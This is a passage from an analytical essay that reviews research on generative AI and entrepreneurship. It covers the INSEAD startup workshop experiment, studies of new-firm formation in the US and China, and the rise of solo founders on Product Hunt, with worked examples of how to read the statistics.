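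Demand for labour, measured by the roles founders planned to advertise, did not fall, although many companies built around AI are small. *AI-Native Firms*, a related INSEAD working paper on venture-backed startups, reports that AI-native startups have 25% fewer staff than other startups of the same age and industry. Their shares of entry-level workers and managers are each about 15% lower, but their valuations are comparable. Investors may have been paying extra for anything labelled AI in those years, so a similar valuation with fewer people is weak evidence of higher productivity.

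### How one firm in ten can double an average

Startup revenue is extremely uneven, so a few firms can create a large difference between the averages of two groups. Here are two invented groups of ten startups each.

| Startups, ranked by revenue | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest five | $0 each | $0 each |
| Next four | $2,000 each | $2,000 each |
| Top one | $32,000 | $68,000 |
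| Average of all ten | $4,000 | $7,600 |

The treated group's average is 1.9 times the control group's, but nine of the ten startups earn the same in both groups, so the median is also the same.

The real results were less extreme. The researchers compared the two groups at different points in their rankings, such as the startup that beat 90% of its own group. The gains in revenue and investment raised were largest at the 90th percentile and above. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives an example of what such a success could look like. One participating startup used AI to classify tenders, check them against the rules and price its bids. It hired no technical staff and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four paying customers during the programme.

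The top tenth of each group contained only about 26 startups, and the top twentieth about 13. If the lottery put three or four extra promising startups in one group, that alone could change the revenue ratio a lot. The increase in AI uses doesn't depend on a few exceptional firms, so it is a safer result than the revenue ratio of 1.9.

### Who ends up at the top

Nielsen reports that the gains at the top were not limited to founders with technical training, nor strongly concentrated among startups that were ahead when the programme began. Thinkingaides likewise reports no difference in gains by technical background or early traction, meaning the progress a startup had already made with a product, revenue or investment. Both findings count against reading the gains at the top as a rich-get-richer pattern.

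These findings are compatible, because a firm's position at the end can differ from its position at the start. Suppose that each invented group has twenty startups, ten with early traction and ten without, and that both sets of ten follow the pattern in the table. The workshops then add an average of $3,600 per startup in both sets, but all of the added revenue still goes to two breakout firms, one from each set. Revenue becomes more unequal, but early traction doesn't predict which firms benefit.

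The INSEAD experiment therefore doesn't fit the rich-get-richer pattern, even though results became more uneven. Kim and colleagues treat the lack of a difference between stronger and weaker startups as support for their explanation, because general business skill should have given the stronger startups a larger gain. In Kenya, by contrast, past earnings predicted who gained from the AI adviser.

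The evidence for equal gains is weaker than the evidence for gains at the top. The margin of error on the difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample is twice the margin on the overall effect. With 515 startups and such uneven revenue, the study could miss a sizeable advantage for the stronger half. The score for early traction is also crude. It gives one point each for having revenue, investment and a launched product, so a startup with one small sale gets the same revenue point as one with thousands of sales.

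The score also misses advantages that don't show up in technical training or early revenue, such as a better idea, a large potential market or a talent for selling. Any of these could explain why some startups took off while others gained little from the same workshops. Nobody can observe the same startup with and without the workshops, so the experiment can't show which firms would have reached the top anyway.

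Startups that were behind clearly gained more on one outcome, having customers. The effect was 19.6 percentage points larger for startups that had none at the start. Given the average effect of 11 points, that implies a gain of roughly 22 points for them and 2 points for the others. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a startup that already has customers can't win its first one.

### Free credits and willing founders

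Most small businesses have little in common with these startups. The founders had applied to a programme about AI, wanted to grow fast and often sold software. *Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) shows that startup accelerators tend to attract stronger companies. A team of four can also change its way of working in a weekend, as Buteau notes, while a company with departments and old software may need months.

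The free resources were generous too. Among small firms in JPMorganChase's records that paid for AI, the median spent about $30 a month in 2025. At that rate, $25,000 would last almost 70 years. Founders who don't have to worry about the bill can try more ideas, including ones that fail. Case studies might help an owner on a $20 subscription much less, or they might help more if such owners have never seen a good example. We can't tell which from this experiment.

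Ten weeks is long enough to make a first sale but too short to learn whether customers come back. Faster early sales could grow into a lasting lead, or the control startups could find the same uses for AI a few months later and catch up. The plan listed 585 enrolled startups, but the analysis covers 515. If some left because of the workshops, the groups would no longer be comparable, although their nearly equal final sizes are reassuring.

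A short experiment can also miss the harm mistakes cause. Kim and colleagues draw on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one bad step can ruin the value of all the others. Thinkingaides points out that the researchers counted tasks without measuring their quality, and that some of the reported uses look fragile. One startup replaced a part-time designer with AI. Another used an AI agent to plan clinical trials, and thinkingaides worries that no specialist checked the plans. A startup like that would report more finished tasks and lower costs straight away, but a regulator might object a year later.

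### Can know-how be taught more widely?

If owners mainly lack ideas about where to use AI, a few hours of good case studies, which are cheap to copy, could help them more than a discount on software. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2017) also found that teaching helped more than resources in Start-Up Chile, a government programme. Cash and shared office space had no detectable effect on fundraising, size or survival. Startups that also received business schooling raised $112,000 on average instead of $37,000, and had 1.8 employees instead of 0.9. These estimates apply to startups near the programme's selection cutoffs, so the weakest applicants might have gained less.

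Training can also help people by persuading them to stop. In *Learning to Quit?*, Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024) gave short, intensive training to a random group drawn from 553 science and technology startups in 12 American co-working spaces. Trained founders were more likely to close their companies, and closed them sooner. Their surviving companies were more likely to raise outside money than those in the control group. This difference could appear even if the training improved no business, because the average survivor looks better once the weakest founders have left. Giving up a bad idea early saves a founder time and money, so the six-month survival figures in the INSEAD experiment will be hard to interpret without knowing why startups closed.

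Neither study tested AI training, and most trials that do are small, like the student trial in *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, or still running. INSEAD (2026) announced a ten-week summer programme for hundreds of non-technical entrepreneurs, many of them MBA students, which aims for each to launch a business and earn revenue. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, it would be hard to tell whether the course caused any good results.

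The US Small Business Administration set up Small Business Development Centers around the country to train and advise owners. The *AI for Main Street Act*, a bill in Congress, would require these centres to help small businesses use AI. According to CongressDocket, which tracks bills, this includes help with evaluating AI and best practices for using it. Senator Husted's office (2026) lists more specific subjects: making business functions more efficient, planning for unexpected events, protecting data and intellectual property, and improving cybersecurity.

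The House of Representatives passed the bill by 395 votes to 14 on 20 January 2026, and it reached the Senate six days later. In June 2026 BillTrack50, another tracking service, still listed its arrival there as the latest step. Senator Young's office (2026) had announced a Senate version on 7 January, with endorsements from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and Salesforce, which sells business software with AI features. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and has to be reintroduced.

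Some of these subjects address real worries, such as the privacy and security concerns in Intuit's survey. But the INSEAD experiment suggests that owners also need to see how a business like theirs changed its work, and a presentation-software company is a poor model for a plumber. A closer match from the experiment is a startup that rebuilt dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection for field services as a chain of AI modules. A plumber who works alone does all four jobs, so seeing how that chain works could help even one who never plans to hire.

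The centres would still have to decide how hard to push owners to use AI. Some owners who say that AI doesn't apply to them may be right, and a course that leads them to reorganise a business that worked well could do harm. Unlike the Kenyan chatbot, advisers who know an owner's accounts can catch such mistakes.

The training could also widen the gap between small firms if most places at the centres go to owners who plan to grow and have staff to cover for them, even if everyone who attends gains equally. Baek and Hegde found that stronger ventures were more likely to enter accelerators.

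## New firms in the United States and China since ChatGPT

The Kenyan and INSEAD experiments can't show whether AI leads more people to start firms, because their participants already had a business or wanted to build one. Americans have filed more business applications since ChatGPT came out, but the surge started earlier. Finney's *Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics*, which charts the official counts, shows monthly applications passing 400,000 in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They averaged 425,000 a month in 2022 and 468,000 in 2025, a rise of 10%. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026), using numbers from the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports 5.6 million applications in 2025 and a 24% rise since ChatGPT came out. The 24% presumably compares single months.

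A national total also mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed after 2022. To better isolate AI's effect, economists compare industries or neighbourhoods that AI could change a lot with those it could barely affect.

### Scoring industries by what people ask Claude

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, score American industries by what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. Anthropic publishes an index of how large a share of Claude conversations concerns each of about 19,000 work tasks. The three economists took the figures for December 2024, combined the tasks into a score for each of 923 occupations, and then averaged the occupations in each industry:

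industry exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the industry's jobs × occupation's score)

If programmers scored 0.3 and made up 30% of an industry's jobs, and all other workers scored zero, the industry would score 0.09. Software ranks near the top, car manufacturing and health care in the middle, and mining and delivery at the bottom.

Bena and colleagues then compare industries above and below the median score, before and after generative AI spread in late 2022. The median industry scores 0.004 and only a quarter score above 0.008, so AI hardly touches about half of the "high" exposure group, and the two groups are less distinct than "high" and "low" suggest.

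The score also dates from two years after ChatGPT's release, so a boom in software startups would have led people to ask Claude more software questions and made the industry look more exposed. This is probably a minor problem, since the ranking agrees closely with two widely used measures built from other sources. A score based on Microsoft's Copilot also gives similar results.

### Twenty per cent or four?

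| Data | What it counts | Extra growth in more exposed industries |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, broad sectors | All business applications | 3.8% |
| Census Bureau, broad sectors | Applications from corporations | 5.5% |
| Census Bureau, broad sectors | Firms projected to hire staff within a year | 5.6% |
| Data Axle, a commercial business directory, 286 narrow industries | Newly founded firms | over 20% |

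The paper leads with the last figure, which is about five times the first. Part of the gap comes from how finely industries are divided. Broad sectors make the comparison less precise, because the sector that includes computer services also includes veterinary clinics.

Some of the rest comes from how the 20% estimate is calculated. It gives every industry equal weight, and half of the yearly industry counts were seven new firms or fewer, so a rise from 4 new firms to 5 counts for nearly as much as a rise from 400 to 500. The chance that an exposed industry had any new firms rose by 11 percentage points. If the industries behind that rise each went from no new firms to one, that alone would produce more than a third of the estimated effect. The 20% therefore applies to the average exposed industry, not to the national total of new firms. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about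 4% to 47%.

The directory also seems to miss most new firms. It counts about 18,000 a year, while the Census projections in the same paper come to about 315,000 new employers. If it lists firms with websites sooner than others, its most recent data will overstate new firms in industries such as software. For the country as a whole, 4% to 6% is the safer estimate. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar 6% rise in new startups in more exposed markets, using databases of companies that might attract venture capital (money from investors who buy stakes in young firms).

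Exposed sectors don't seem to have been growing faster before ChatGPT. In the Census data, they moved together with less exposed sectors until late 2022, then a gap opened and widened over time. A rebound from the pandemic doesn't seem to explain the gap. The effect gets larger when Bena and colleagues leave out 2020, and it remains when they let industries that lost many firms in 2020 and 2021 follow their own trend.

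Many of the new firms sell AI products rather than just using AI to run their business. Bena and colleagues used AI tools to classify startups from their websites and other public sources. Among the startups founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 42.8% sold a product or service built on generative AI. About 95% of all startups selling such products, regardless of founding year, depended heavily or substantially on models from outside suppliers, so their costs and survival depend partly on those suppliers.

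### How smaller firms can add up to more jobs

New firms in exposed industries are smaller. In the directory, the whole increase came from firms that started below their industry's median size. Among 42,537 startups in Crunchbase, a database of young companies, those in more exposed categories had about 25% fewer staff at the end of their first year than they would otherwise have had. Kim and Kang's *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* likewise found that solo founders drove a sharp increase in product launches.

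Yet employment in firms less than two years old rose about 7% more in exposed industries than in others, and average monthly pay in them rose by $222, or 5%. Total jobs are the number of firms multiplied by staff per firm, so they can rise while firms shrink, as long as enough firms enter. With 20% more firms, the break-even point is a fall in size of one sixth. The average startup in the Crunchbase sample had 4.6 staff, which gives this illustration:

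| | Firms | Staff per firm | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 4.6 | 460 |
| 20% more firms, each 10% smaller | 120 | 4.14 | 497 |
| 20% more firms, each 25% smaller | 120 | 3.45 | 414 |

The paper's headline numbers match the bottom row, where jobs fall by 10%. They don't strictly contradict the 7% rise in jobs, because the three figures come from three datasets. The 25% figure describes ambitious startups, while the 7% figure covers all employers in official payroll records and is more direct evidence. But the 7% rise is only weakly significant, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 17% rise.

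Gupta and colleagues found no net job gain among startups. New startups in exposed markets were 7% smaller but more numerous, and their total employment rose by about 5%. Existing startups cut enough jobs to cancel this out. Both papers could be right about new firms, since Bena and colleagues didn't subtract job losses at existing startups from their gain. They found no clear change in employment at older firms in general.

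The mix of jobs also changed. Software developers rose from 6.6% to 11.3% of startup employment, while the shares of chief executives, marketing managers and general managers fell the most. Some of this shift comes from firms getting smaller and having less to manage.

### Away from the venture capital hubs

The strongest American evidence for the levelling argument is geographic. Bena and colleagues found that the number of new firms rose about 25% more in exposed industries than in others outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital, while within those states there was no difference. They also found that in counties where an industry already employed an unusually large share of local workers, entry in exposed industries fell by about 14% relative to other industries, while it rose elsewhere.

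They conclude that AI stands in for local specialists and reduces the need for nearby investors. But venture investors also pulled back as interest rates rose, which would have hurt startups most in the states that rely on them. Business formation would then have shifted away from the hubs even if AI had not made it easier elsewhere. Their finding that new firms reached more counties is even weaker evidence, because a larger number of firms will usually land in more places.

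Payroll data also give reason to doubt that AI is letting founders outside the large technology hubs do without a first hire. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) used data from Gusto, a payroll company, to compare information and professional services firms founded in 2023 with those founded in 2024. After a year, the 2024 firms had about 6% fewer employees. The difference was 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and around 10% in other large technology hubs, but firms elsewhere were not meaningfully smaller. The data leave out founders who hire nobody, though, and the 2023 firms are an imperfect baseline because they also had chatbots from the start.

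### Chinese districts with AI patents

Cai and colleagues use a fuller source, the register of every company founded in China from 2021 to 2024. They exclude self-employed people who registered as household businesses, which leaves 12.8 million firms but omits many of the smallest traders.

The comparison covers 166,156 map cells of about five square kilometres each. Only 10,183 of them had an AI patent filed between 2010 and 2019, which is used as a sign of local AI expertise. After ChatGPT's release, cells with a patent gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. Over eight quarters, that adds up to about 410,000 additional firms across the 10,183 cells, or 6.0% of the 6.87 million firms registered nationwide in that period.

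That 6% relies on a few cells with very high values. When Cai and colleagues cap those values, the five extra firms become 3.7 or 2.5, depending on the cap, which would lower the national share to about 4% or 3%. However, the method also leaves out any firms ChatGPT may have helped create in the other 94% of cells.

New firm entry rose most in retail, followed by business services and the promotion and application of technology. It changed little or fell in construction and manufacturing. Firms that apply AI accounted for far more of the rise than firms that build it. All of the increase came from small firms, whose entry rose by 7.7 per cell per quarter, while large-firm entry fell by 3.1.

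The evidence that AI helped beginners is weaker than the paper's "co-founder" theme suggests. Cai and colleagues call founders experienced if they had started another firm in the previous three years. Among small firms, the share of experienced founders fell by 2.5 percentage points in the AI cells relative to others, from an average of about 16%. Among all firms, it fell by 0.4 points. New firms also had fewer shareholders and executives, but the drop was only one shareholder per 47 firms and one executive per 62.

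### AI districts or busy districts?

The results are in numbers of firms, not percentages, and the AI cells are mostly in the big cities. Suppose a central district registers 50 firms a quarter and a village registers two. If registrations rise by 10% in both, the district gains five firms and the village gains 0.2. A comparison of counts would show an apparent effect of 4.8 firms even though both places grew at the same rate.

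This could account for the whole result. Registrations across China rose 15% from the period before ChatGPT to the period after, with small-firm registrations up 76% and large-firm registrations down 19%. The right-hand column below applies those national percentages equally to every cell, assuming that the AI cells initially had 45% of registrations.

| Extra firms per AI cell and quarter | Cai and colleagues' estimate | If every cell followed the national trend |
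|---|---|---|
| All new firms | +5.0 | +4.7 |
| Small firms | +7.7 | +7.7 |
| Large firms | −3.1 | −3.5 |

The 45% is a guess chosen to fit, and the true share may be lower, but it is plausible for districts concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. The paper's placebo tests don't rule this out. Most cells chosen at random have little activity, so they would show no effect either way. A test on places that were already busy found only 1.2 extra small firms, but its "busy" group included half of all cells. Repeating the analysis with percentage changes would resolve this.

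If the national trend explains the increase in new firms, ChatGPT is only one possible cause of that trend. China dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. One would expect shops, restaurants and entertainment venues to open after that, and all three industries are among those with more new firms. City governments also began subsidising cloud computing and digital startups in 2023. Cai and colleagues control for anything that affected a whole city equally, but a subsidy aimed at a technology park would go to the same cells that had AI patents.

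When discussing the paper at a webinar in January 2026, Hui Chen of MIT raised a related worry that earlier AI patents may simply indicate local innovation hubs. Chen also noted that only 6% of cells count as AI cells, and asked for an equally selective test using patents unrelated to AI. The existing test labels a quarter of all cells as strong in other technologies, which makes the effect of those technologies more likely to be diluted.

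### When "small" is a promise on a form

Cai and colleagues' cutoff of 1 million yuan for small firms is based on registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to put into the company. A 2013 reform let shareholders choose their own deadline for paying it, but lawmakers reversed that in December 2023. Shareholders must now pay in the declared amount within five years, according to Insurance Journal's *China Sets Tougher Capital Rules for Registering New Firms* (2023). The rule took effect on 1 July 2024. Companies that already existed have a transition period until mid-2027, according to International Bar Association's *The changes in the registered capital system under the new Company Law*.

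A founder who would once have declared 2 million yuan of registered capital to impress customers now has a good reason to declare 500,000. The same firm would then be counted as small instead of large. Lower declarations can't explain why total registrations rose, or why the shift towards small firms was already under way in 2023, although founders who followed the debate may have acted early. But they weaken the finding that experienced founders began choosing smaller ventures, because Cai and colleagues also measure venture size by registered capital.

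Chen asked whether AI was replacing ambitious startups with marginal ones, and roughly estimated that declared capital fell by 1.2 trillion yuan a year. That estimate assumes 1.4 large firms per cell and quarter after ChatGPT, but the paper's total of 2.94 million large firms implies about 2.2. Using 2.2 reduces the estimated fall to less than 0.2 trillion yuan a year.

### Spreading out and clustering

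In the United States, new firms spread beyond the established hubs, while in China their numbers rose most where AI expertise already existed. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies work on very different scales. Bena and colleagues compare states and counties, and Cai and colleagues compare neighbourhoods a few kilometres apart. New firms could reach many more cities and still open, within each city, in the district where the engineers work. Excluding Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong lowers the Chinese estimate from five extra firms per cell to four, so the richest places don't fully account for the increase.

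Technical skill matters in both countries. American founders in exposed industries increasingly came from occupations that use AI heavily. On LinkedIn, they mentioned AI and machine learning skills about twice as often as before, and fundraising and deal-making skills about a third less often. Some of this must be fashion, since few people would have listed generative AI on a profile in 2021. Chen noted that the Chinese result is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as an equaliser, and suggested that founders without technical training may still need experts nearby. On this evidence, AI may have made founders' location and investors matter less, but not their technical knowledge.

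### Did layoffs push people into business?

A rise in new firms would be a poor sign of opportunity if the founders had lost their jobs to AI. Bao, Lou and Sun raised this possibility for the technology sector in 2025. Bena and colleagues tested it by looking at founders' previous employers and pay. After 2022, founders in exposed industries were more likely to come from companies that were expanding fast, and no more likely to come from companies that were shrinking. Their previous pay had not dropped relative to other founders', and they were no more likely to take a pay cut when they started their firms.

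An expanding company can still lay off its copywriters, so this doesn't rule out that job losses pushed people to start businesses. Gupta and colleagues offer more direct evidence by tracking people after they left their jobs. Staff left exposed startups at a higher rate after ChatGPT, and many spent about six months without work or took jobs that paid less. Hardly any of the increase in departures came from people leaving to found companies.

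Both tests rely on startup databases and LinkedIn profiles, neither of which would list a laid-off translator who registers as a freelancer as a founder. Marchesi and Tang's *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* covers more of these people and finds that American workers in occupations suited to AI became more likely to move into self-employment after ChatGPT. These workers could have seen an opportunity or lacked other work. The evidence against layoffs as the cause is therefore fairly good for startups but weak for one-person businesses.

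### Real firms and their survival

Most American business applications never lead to a firm with staff. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) lists 534,947 applications for September 2026, and the Bureau expects 29,022 of them, or about one in 18, to lead to a firm with employees within a year. The rest aren't necessarily failures, because a consultant with no staff may apply for a tax number just to open a bank account. But AI makes it easy to set up an online shop in an afternoon, and a person can file an application for a shop that never sells anything.

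The Bureau seems to have had similar doubts. From January 2026 it removed applications linked to internet sales from its "high-propensity" series, which counts the applications most likely to lead to a firm with a payroll. U.S. Census Bureau (2026) connects the change with a periodic review of which applications turn into businesses. It made the same change to its series on corporations. Bena and colleagues use both counts, and their estimate is slightly larger for projected employers than for all applications, so empty filings probably don't explain the American increase.

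Marchesi and Tang found more new firms in exposed industries and no change in the closure rate. That is mildly reassuring, but their data stop in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when few of the new firms had had time to fail. There is no comparable evidence on closures for China. Chen wanted to see survival, sales and funding before deciding whether the boom was more than a gold rush. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on the same question as Marchesi and Tang's study, develops its own industry measure, the AI Assistance Score.

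### Money, and who had it already

Cheaper entry seems to have led investors to give smaller first cheques to more founders. Gupta and colleagues found that venture firms with a record in exposed markets cut their average first investment by 12% and made 7% more first investments, leaving the total about the same. This agrees with the INSEAD experiment, where startups that learned to make wide use of AI wanted to raise less money.

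However, among startups founded before ChatGPT, those more exposed to AI became more likely to raise venture capital after its release. The estimated increase is 21% for a hypothetical startup in which AI could affect every task, or roughly 7% for one with the average exposure of 31%. A startup can need less money to begin and still attract more later, and this later funding favours firms that are already doing well.

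None of these studies records founders' savings. The closest substitute is pay in their previous job, which Bena and colleagues take from estimates based on LinkedIn profiles. Their figures imply that the median founder earned about $230,000 a year and that three quarters earned more than roughly $116,000. Before founding their startups, 71% had been managers or held more senior positions. The sample includes only founders with LinkedIn profiles whose startups are listed on Crunchbase, so they are richer than the average person opening a business.

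Within this group, founders in exposed industries after 2022 were less likely to have been managers and had slightly less formal education, but their previous pay was no lower. AI seems to have opened startup founding to more engineers without management experience, but there is no sign here that it did the same for people without money. The share of women didn't change detectably, and 78% of the founders in the sample are men.

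## Solo founders and teams on Product Hunt

Product Hunt is a website where people announce new apps and other software. Users upvote each day's launches and the site ranks them, so it shows how new products were received. Business registers count new firms but don't show this. Each page can also name the product's "makers", so researchers can tell whether someone launched alone. The site also includes attempts that registers miss, because some makers launch before they register a company and many never register one.

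*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, by Kim, Kang and Song of Seoul National University, covers 160,143 Product Hunt launches. Yearly launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches.

### What "90% more" means

The figure comes from a difference-in-differences estimate on a logarithmic scale, with 2022 as the base year. The coefficient for 2025 is 0.621. If a group's growth factor is its launches in 2025 divided by its launches in 2022, then:

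log(solo growth factor) − log(team growth factor) = 0.621

solo growth factor ÷ team growth factor = e^0.621 ≈ 1.86

The 86% is how much larger the growth factor was for solo launches than for team launches, so solo launches may have grown by more or less than 86%. If team launches rose by 10%, for example, solo launches would have risen by about 105% (1.10 × 1.86 ≈ 2.05).

The same conversion works for the other years.

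| Year | Coefficient | Solo launches relative to team launches, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.061 | 6% higher |
| 2020 | 0.047 | 5% higher |
| 2021 | −0.105 | 10% lower |
| 2023 | 0.093 | 10% higher |
| 2024 | 0.205 | 23% higher |
| 2025 | 0.621 | 86% higher |

The change in 2023 is no larger than the dip in 2021, before ChatGPT. Kim, Kang and Song attribute that dip to three unusual months, but leaving those months out only shrinks the coefficient from −0.105 to −0.069. The ratio can therefore move noticeably without generative AI. The 2025 figure is far outside that range. Its timing, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, fits later tools that build a working app from a description better than it fits the original chatbot.

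The estimate shows how much faster solo launches grew than team launches, but not how many launches AI caused, because teams could use AI too. It also counts products rather than founders, so solo launches would rise if AI let existing solo founders launch more often, even with no newcomers. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026), a post for the payments company Stripe, quotes a man who has founded 34 startups alone.

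The study's data end in July 2025, before most of the boom in launches. Makers launched 82,669 products in 2025 and 192,214 between 1 January and 12 November 2026, according to *Product Hunt Pulse* from the tracking site hunted.space.

### New fields and abandoned products

The solo share of launches rose most in fields that teams used to dominate, such as financial technology and subscription business software. Across the 100 most common categories, it rose about 6.5 percentage points more in a category where solo makers had 60% of launches before ChatGPT than in one where they had 80%. This is partly arithmetic, because a category that is already 90% solo can't rise by more than 10 points. Still, the pattern fits the argument that AI levels the field by standing in for a co-founder with a missing skill.

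Before ChatGPT, 95.1% of solo launches on Product Hunt had no follow-up post within twelve months, and afterwards 97% had none. Some of those products may have carried on without another post, but many were probably side projects or quick tests. National filings show a similar pattern. Wink's *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (2026) reports that the number of solo business applications has doubled since 2019 while the number of full-time owners is flat. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) adds that tax changes pushed some Etsy and eBay sellers to register.

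The number of products that solo makers kept developing probably grew, even though the share of solo launches with no update within a year rose to 97%. Before ChatGPT, 49 of every 1,000 solo launches had an update within a year. Afterwards, 30 of every 1,000 did. Since solo launches roughly doubled, that is about 60 updated products for every 49 before.

A founder who tests an idea in a weekend and drops it also loses much less than one who spends a year and their savings on it. Kim, Kang and Song found signs of wider experimentation. Solo makers' products began to combine descriptive tags in rarer ways, and the increase in rarity was about 4% larger than for teams. Tags are a crude measure of originality, though, since a maker can add an unusual one to an ordinary product.

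### Who gets the top places

Before ChatGPT's release, teams made about a fifth of all launches but took half the places in the daily top ten. Afterwards they took slightly more than half.

| Daily rank | Teams' share before ChatGPT | Teams' share after | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 49.7% | 53.0% | +3.3 | 0.006 |
| Top 30 | 38.1% | 39.5% | +1.4 | 0.057 |
| Top 50 | 34.4% | 33.9% | −0.5 | 0.389 |
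| All ranked launches | 34.2% | 19.1% | −15.1 | below 0.001 |

The bottom row compares two very different lists. Before ChatGPT, 99% of the ranked launches in the data reached the top 50, but only 46% did afterwards because the list had grown much longer. According to the paper's main text, teams' share of all products fell by two percentage points, not 15. The estimated growth in solo launches implies a fall of about four points.

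Product Hunt's top ten has the same number of places no matter how many products launch. Solo makers took 3,171 of those places in the 32 months before ChatGPT and 3,036 in the 32 months after, although they launched about twice as many products in the later period. A solo launch's chance of reaching the top ten therefore fell from roughly one in 13 to one in 30. Teams' chances also fell, from about 30% to 20%.

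Large teams made most of the gains. Teams of more than five people increased their share of top-ten places from 9.6% to 11.6%, and teams of four increased theirs from 6.0% to 7.1%. The shares held by teams of two and three barely changed.

Kim, Kang and Song conclude that AI has made it easier to build a first version, which used to stop many people, and that the hard part is now developing, coordinating and refining a product until it is better than the rest. They argue that this takes practical knowledge spread across several people, which AI models can't fully replace, partly because different models tend to give similar answers.

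This account is reasonable, but the rankings test only part of it. Products are ranked on launch day, so a product's rank can reflect refinement before the launch but not the long work of improving it afterwards. The INSEAD experiment, where the biggest revenue gains went to a few startups at the top, followed its companies for longer.

### Weak entries, votes and moderators

More weak products could lower solo founders' average success rate without harming any of them. Suppose 80 solo founders and 20 teams launch on one day, and each group takes five of the top ten places. If another 80 solo founders launch products that nobody votes for, the average solo founder's chance of a top-ten place falls from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the original 80 still have their five places.

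This explains much of the fall in solo makers' odds but not the rise in teams' share of the top ten, since products that nobody votes for don't displace anyone there. Something else moved about three of every hundred top-ten places from solo makers to teams.

Votes are one possible explanation for the increase in teams' advantage since ChatGPT. Product Hunt says its ranking uses points that come mainly from upvotes and partly from comments. Rajiv Ayyangar, the site's chief executive, advises makers to be as loud as possible and to treat a launch as an excuse to tell friends, family and their wider network. A team of six can draw on six such networks. Teams had this advantage before ChatGPT, so it explains the increase only if votes from friends now matter more, perhaps because users can't look at hundreds of products a day. The site tries to discount votes that don't come from genuine users,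 but a colleague's sincere vote is hard to tell from a stranger's.

The makers on a page can also include designers and engineers who aren't founders, so a startup with one founder and five employees may count as a team of six. Cao (2019) left large technology companies out of *Information Frictions in New Venture Finance* because the paper is about funding for new ventures, and noted that their announcements almost always rank near the top. Kim, Kang and Song don't mention excluding them. If AI companies such as OpenAI announced more products after 2022, the share of large teams would have risen even if startup teams stayed the same size.

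A change in the site's rules may matter more than either. Moderators choose which launches to feature on the front page, and the site's users rarely view the products they leave out. By hunted.space's count, moderators featured 37% of launches in 2023 (about 42 products a day), 17% in 2024 and 6% in 2025 (about 14 a day). With only 14 featured products competing for ten top places in 2025, moderators were doing most of the sorting that voters used to do.

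Product Hunt (2024) wrote in its newsletter that it had raised its standard for featuring products: "We can't just feature everyone's AI wrapper." An AI wrapper is a simple product built on another company's model, which one person can make in a weekend. The team share of the top ten rose by 3.3 percentage points in a plain before-and-after comparison, and stricter moderation alone could produce a change of that size, although the moderators may have removed only products that voters would have ignored anyway. Repeating the comparison using only launches from 2023, before the moderators became so strict, would help separate the effect of moderation from that of AI tools.

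### What a high rank is worth

A high Product Hunt rank is a weak sign of business success. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) matched 67,292 featured launches from 2019 to 2025 with funding records. Within 18 months, 0.78% of the launches were followed by a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. The rate was 2.22% for products ranked first on their day, about four times the 0.51% for those ranked eleventh or lower.

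The best predictor in the model combined the number of makers with the number of votes, and the number of makers alone came second. Team size therefore seems to provide information that votes don't. Larger teams may be more skilled, as Kim, Kang and Song would expect. They may also belong to companies with more money, since 88% of the launches that led to a Series A came from companies that had already raised a smaller round and could afford staff.

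Ranks also affect funding directly. Cao used days when a big company's announcement pushed startups down the list through no fault of their own, such as Amazon's launch announcement for its Go shop in December 2016, which drew over 6,000 upvotes. Losing one place reduced a startup's chance of raising early funding within six months by 0.23 percentage points, against an average of 2.43%. The effect was mainly on teams with members outside the main venture capital centres, who have fewer other ways to reach investors. The site can therefore help outsiders, but only if they rank well, and top places have become much harder for solo makers to win.

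Product Hunt's voters are not typical customers. *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments* (Cao, Koning and Nanda, 2024) found that nine in ten users on a typical day were men and that products aimed at women grew 45% less. A good product for nurses or hairdressers could therefore rank badly and still sell. Nearly all launches on the site are also digital, so these findings don't apply directly to a bakery or a building firm.

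### Solo founders among new companies

Data from companies that serve startups show the same rise in solo founding, at very different levels. Carta sells software for tracking who owns a company's shares. Solo founders started 23.7% of new companies on Carta in 2019 and 36.3% in the first half of 2025, according to *Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025). Carey reports that solo founders account for 63% of the corporations formed in the second quarter of 2026 through Stripe Atlas, an online service for setting up a company. Carta's lower share makes sense, because a company with one owner has little need to track shareholders.

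The speed of the rise is less certain. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* shows a jump from 31% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, but its *Founder Ownership Report 2025* had put the 2024 figure at 35%. Some people who start alone may add a co-founder later, which would lower a year's figure over time, so the 36% for 2025 may also fall.

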